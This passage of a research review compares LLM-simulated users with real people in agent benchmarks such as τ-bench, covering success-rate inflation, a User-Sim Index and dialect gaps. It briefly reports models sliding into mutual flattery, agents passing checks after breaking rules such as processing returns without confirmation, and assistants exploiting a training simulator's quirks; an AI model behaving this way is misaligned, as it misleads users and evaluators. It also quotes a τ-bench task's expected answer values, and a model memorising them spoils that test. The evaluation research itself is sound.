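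Zheng and colleagues separately compared the behaviour of simulated and human cooks. The simulated users reproduced some differences between types of user well. People who wanted few interruptions asked for guidance in 21% of their messages, compared with 48% for those who wanted step-by-step help, and the simulated users showed almost the same gap (18% against 44%). But people replied quickly to only 2% of the assistant's messages, while simulated users replied quickly to 79%. An assistant that depends on frequent replies would therefore look better in the simulation than with real cooks.

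The simulated users in PRISM-X also flattered and agreed with the models more than people did, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.2 for people. The models responded with more flattering, specific and opinionated answers than they gave to people. In human conversations, flattery from either side tended to be followed by more from the other, but when simulated users flattered more, the model then flattered less. A developer using simulated users to test which of two models is more likely to slide into mutual flattery could therefore miss the problem.

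Results also depend on which language model plays the user. Zheng and colleagues tested one assistant on the same 90 cooking episodes with four models playing the user. The assistant helped the user finish in time in 28.9% of episodes with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the user, 23.3% with GPT-6 Astra, 21.1% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2.2% with the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Success rates from different simulators are therefore not comparable. Because the test included only one assistant, it remains unclear whether changing the simulator would also change which assistant performs best.

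## Customer-service tasks: agent scores with people and with language-model users

PRISM-X tested whether simulated users share people's tastes, which nobody can observe directly. In customer-service tasks, the evaluator instead sets the customer's goal in advance and uses a fixed rule to check whether the agent, an assistant that can take actions such as cancelling an order, has met it. A person and a language model can therefore play the same customer, and the evaluator can compare the agent's success rate with each.

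### A customer with written instructions

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has the company's rules, along with tools to read and change the company's database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The run succeeds if the agent's only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain 54.04 and 41.64. This check is fair only if each task has a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked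 the tasks that rarely or never succeeded for ambiguities.

A τ-bench customer has an assigned goal and, unlike a user with a hidden preference vector, could state all of it in the first message. The simulator controls how and when the customer reveals the goal, which can change how hard the task is. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the information-gathering step that the task should have tested.

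People can follow the same instructions, as the customers with assigned preferences did in the flight game. The agent, task and rule stay the same, so the comparison directly tests whether an agent's score with simulated users predicts its score with people.

### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues made such a comparison on all 165 tasks. They had 451 people in the United States play the customers, with three conversations per task, and then had 31 language models play the same parts. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

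The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. With most of the general-purpose language models it did better, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The researchers call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to customers who cooperate too readily and reveal too much. GPT-4o's messages, for example, differed from people's in several ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
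|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed only a name and a postcode, and later could not say which order it was. The person needed eight turns, while GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences and finished in three.

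The difference also appears outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones, on tasks such as planning a trip. People more often worked step by step, while the simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

### The User-Sim Index

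Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine their measurements into a User-Sim Index (USI) from 0 to 100, the average of six scores:

USI = (style + information + clarification + reaction to errors + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + 100 × (1 − rating error)) / 6

The four behaviour scores compare how often simulated and real customers do certain things. For each measure,

match = 100 × 2 × min(simulated rate, human rate) / (simulated rate + human rate)

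Short messages make up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's, which gives a match score of only 7. Its match score for politeness is 48. The researchers calculate the calibration error by grouping the tasks by difficulty and averaging the absolute gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The rating error is the average difference between the simulator's and people's ratings of the same conversations, as a share of the rating scale.

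Among the models simulating users, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better simulators.

A simulator can score high on the index without predicting the agent's score well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error, 0.081, which was also the average error between groups of people. Yet it came 28th of 31 on the index because it did not talk like the participants. GPT-5.1 came fourth with an error of 0.172. Outcomes count for only a sixth of the index, so raising the calibration error by 0.05 lowers the index by less than one point. Calibration error is therefore the better measure for choosing a simulator to predict success rates.

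The behavioural part of the index can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) damaged a simulator in ten ways, such as giving it the wrong goal or telling it to approve broken work. The tests used longer projects, such as building web apps, instead of customer service. The index detected none of the faults. A likely reason is that a simulated user with the wrong goal can still be as brief and blunt as a real one. Three other sets of measures detected five or six faults each. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

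### Ratings and the automatic check

After each conversation in the τ-bench study, the person rated the agent. GPT-5.1 then rated the same conversations and scored the experience much higher than people did. Its ratings exceeded theirs by 55% of the scale's range for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance. But it rated the agent slightly lower than people did on whether it had completed the task.

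People also disagreed with the automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same whether the conversation passed or failed.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the check is "orthogonal" to the quality people perceive, which is slightly too strong for task success. The association between the check and people's verdicts was weak, at 0.168 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), but in 495 independent conversations, one this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times.

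The check may be right despite the disagreement, because a customer sees the conversation but not the database and may leave satisfied although the agent has returned the wrong item. An agent can also pass the check while being slow and unpleasant. Yao and colleagues themselves point out that an agent can pass after breaking a rule, for example by processing a return without the customer's confirmation.

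### Speakers of different kinds of English

Two months earlier, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Most of the nine participant groups had about 40 people, and each person completed four tasks.

Before involving people, the researchers varied the model that played the customer on all 115 retail tasks. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This 8.9-point range is more than twice the 3.5-point gap between the two best agents in the original retail results.

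The agent succeeded in 50.0% of runs when GPT-4o played the customer. The table shows its success with people for comparison. The calibration error is in percentage points, and 0 means perfect agreement at every level of difficulty.

| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
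| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups is well supported. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, speakers of Standard American English had about 1.8 times the odds of success of speakers of African American English. All the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American English speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of race. The gap reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over, but that group included only 22 speakers of African American English.

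The evidence about countries is weaker, and differences in success between them were not statistically significant. A group of 40 people gives only about 27 conversations at each difficulty level, so chance alone would produce a calibration error of roughly 7 points. The simulator may represent Indian customers worse than white Americans, but a 6-point difference between two such groups is not firm evidence that it does.

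The causes of failure also differed between simulated and human customers. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures and the customer alone for 40%. With people, the figures were 24% and 62%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would put too little effort into helping the agent recover from customers' mistakes.

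### Whether simulators make agents look better or worse

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators made the agent look too good. Seshadri and colleagues found that their simulator also did so on average, with 50.0% success against 45.2% for all American participants. However, it underestimated success with Americans on the hardest tasks (0% against 30.8%) and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones (60% against 39.0%).

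The way Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks probably explains part of the underestimate. Their hardest group is three tasks that the agent failed in all five runs with the simulated customer. An agent that normally succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row in about a third of cases. If all success rates were equally common across tasks, an agent that had failed a task five times would succeed in about 14% of new runs with the same simulator. Selection alone could then produce nearly half of the 31-point gap.

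The same calculation lowers the expected rate for the moderately difficult tasks only from 60% to 57%, so it does not explain the overestimate for those tasks. But that comparison also depends on just three tasks and 15 simulated conversations.

The gap between simulated and human scores also depends on which model plays the customer. GPT-4o was among the better-calibrated models in the larger study, with a success rate at most about 10 points from the human one. The larger overestimates came from other models. In the retail tests, the agent scored 8 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer than with GPT-4o, so Seshadri and colleagues would probably have found a larger overestimate if they had compared people with Sonnet 4.5.

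The participants differed as well. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent's average success rate was almost the same as with the simulator, so the overestimate for Americans came from speakers of African American English. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had mostly white participants, and used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which people played their part badly. The agents, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, also differed greatly in ability, and we can't tell from either study how much that contributed.

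Both human scores may underestimate the agent's success with real customers, because participants can misread the instructions for the role they are playing, whereas a customer with a broken air purifier knows what is wrong. Some of the apparent inflation may therefore come from the role-play. But real customers may give up sooner than paid participants, which would lower the agent's success.

### More realistic simulators

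Instructions to behave more like a person have had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

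When Seshadri and colleagues instructed their simulator to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and by 6.2 for Indians, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because the researchers regrouped the tasks by difficulty after each change, which can alter the error even if the simulator's behavior stays the same.

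Another approach is to train a model to behave as a user. In the larger τ-bench study, the agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised models than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions, not to realism. One of the models, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on human conversations, people's explanations of their messages, and 13 realistic behaviours, such as gradually changing the requirements. On τ-bench, they report that agents had a success rate of 63.6% with people and 82.4% to 84.4% with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as customers. Purpose-built simulators, including their own, came closer, with success rates within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

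That comparison may be flawed, because Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent but report the same human figure as the earlier study did for GPT-5.2. If they reused that figure, a stronger agent could account for part of the excess. A simulator can also produce the right average by accident, for instance if it reveals too much information on some tasks and leaves out requirements on others.

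Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, address that combination of faults by rewarding their simulator, UserLM-2.0, for conveying the whole task and for fooling a second model that learns to tell its messages from people's. They counted a conversation as valid if it ended properly, covered at least 80% of the task and fooled at least one of three detectors. In everyday chatbot tasks, only 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations met this fairly lenient standard, but the best earlier simulator reached just 14.1%.

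### Whether the order of agents survives

Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulators rank agents in the same order as people do, because people talked to only one agent in each. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tested five simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the index ranked the simulators in nearly the same order as with the first. This result doesn't show how the agents themselves rank, and no people talked to the second one.

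The ranking of agents would stay the same if simulated customers raised every agent's success rate by the same amount, but it can change if some agents depend more on customers volunteering information. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time when the customer states everything at once and 60% when it has to ask, while agent B succeeds 85% and 70% of the time. If 80% of simulated customers state everything at once, A leads by 84% to 82%. If only 30% of people do so, B leads by about 75% to 69%. The flight study found such a reversal, though for different reasons.

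Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people and agents had made things such as apps and games. They measured how well each simulator reproduced a reference ranking of the agents and, separately, how realistically it behaved. The simulator that best reproduced the ranking was not the one that behaved most like people. The reference ranking is indirect, because a language model derived it from real users' reactions, such as accepting or correcting the agent's work.

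Training an assistant with a simulated user can raise its scores with that simulator without clearly improving its results with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one copy of an assistant on conversations with a role-playing language model and another on conversations with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages. The first copy's scores rose with its own simulator, but in a study with 283 people it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% interval 46.4% to 54.8%). The copy trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% (54.3% to 61.9%).

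This is a harsh test of a simulator, because training rewards the assistant for exploiting the simulator's peculiarities. The conversations were also open-ended chats, not customer-service tasks. But the assistant trained with the role-playing model also did much worse when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, so testing it on a different kind of simulated user would have revealed the problem before anyone recruited participants.
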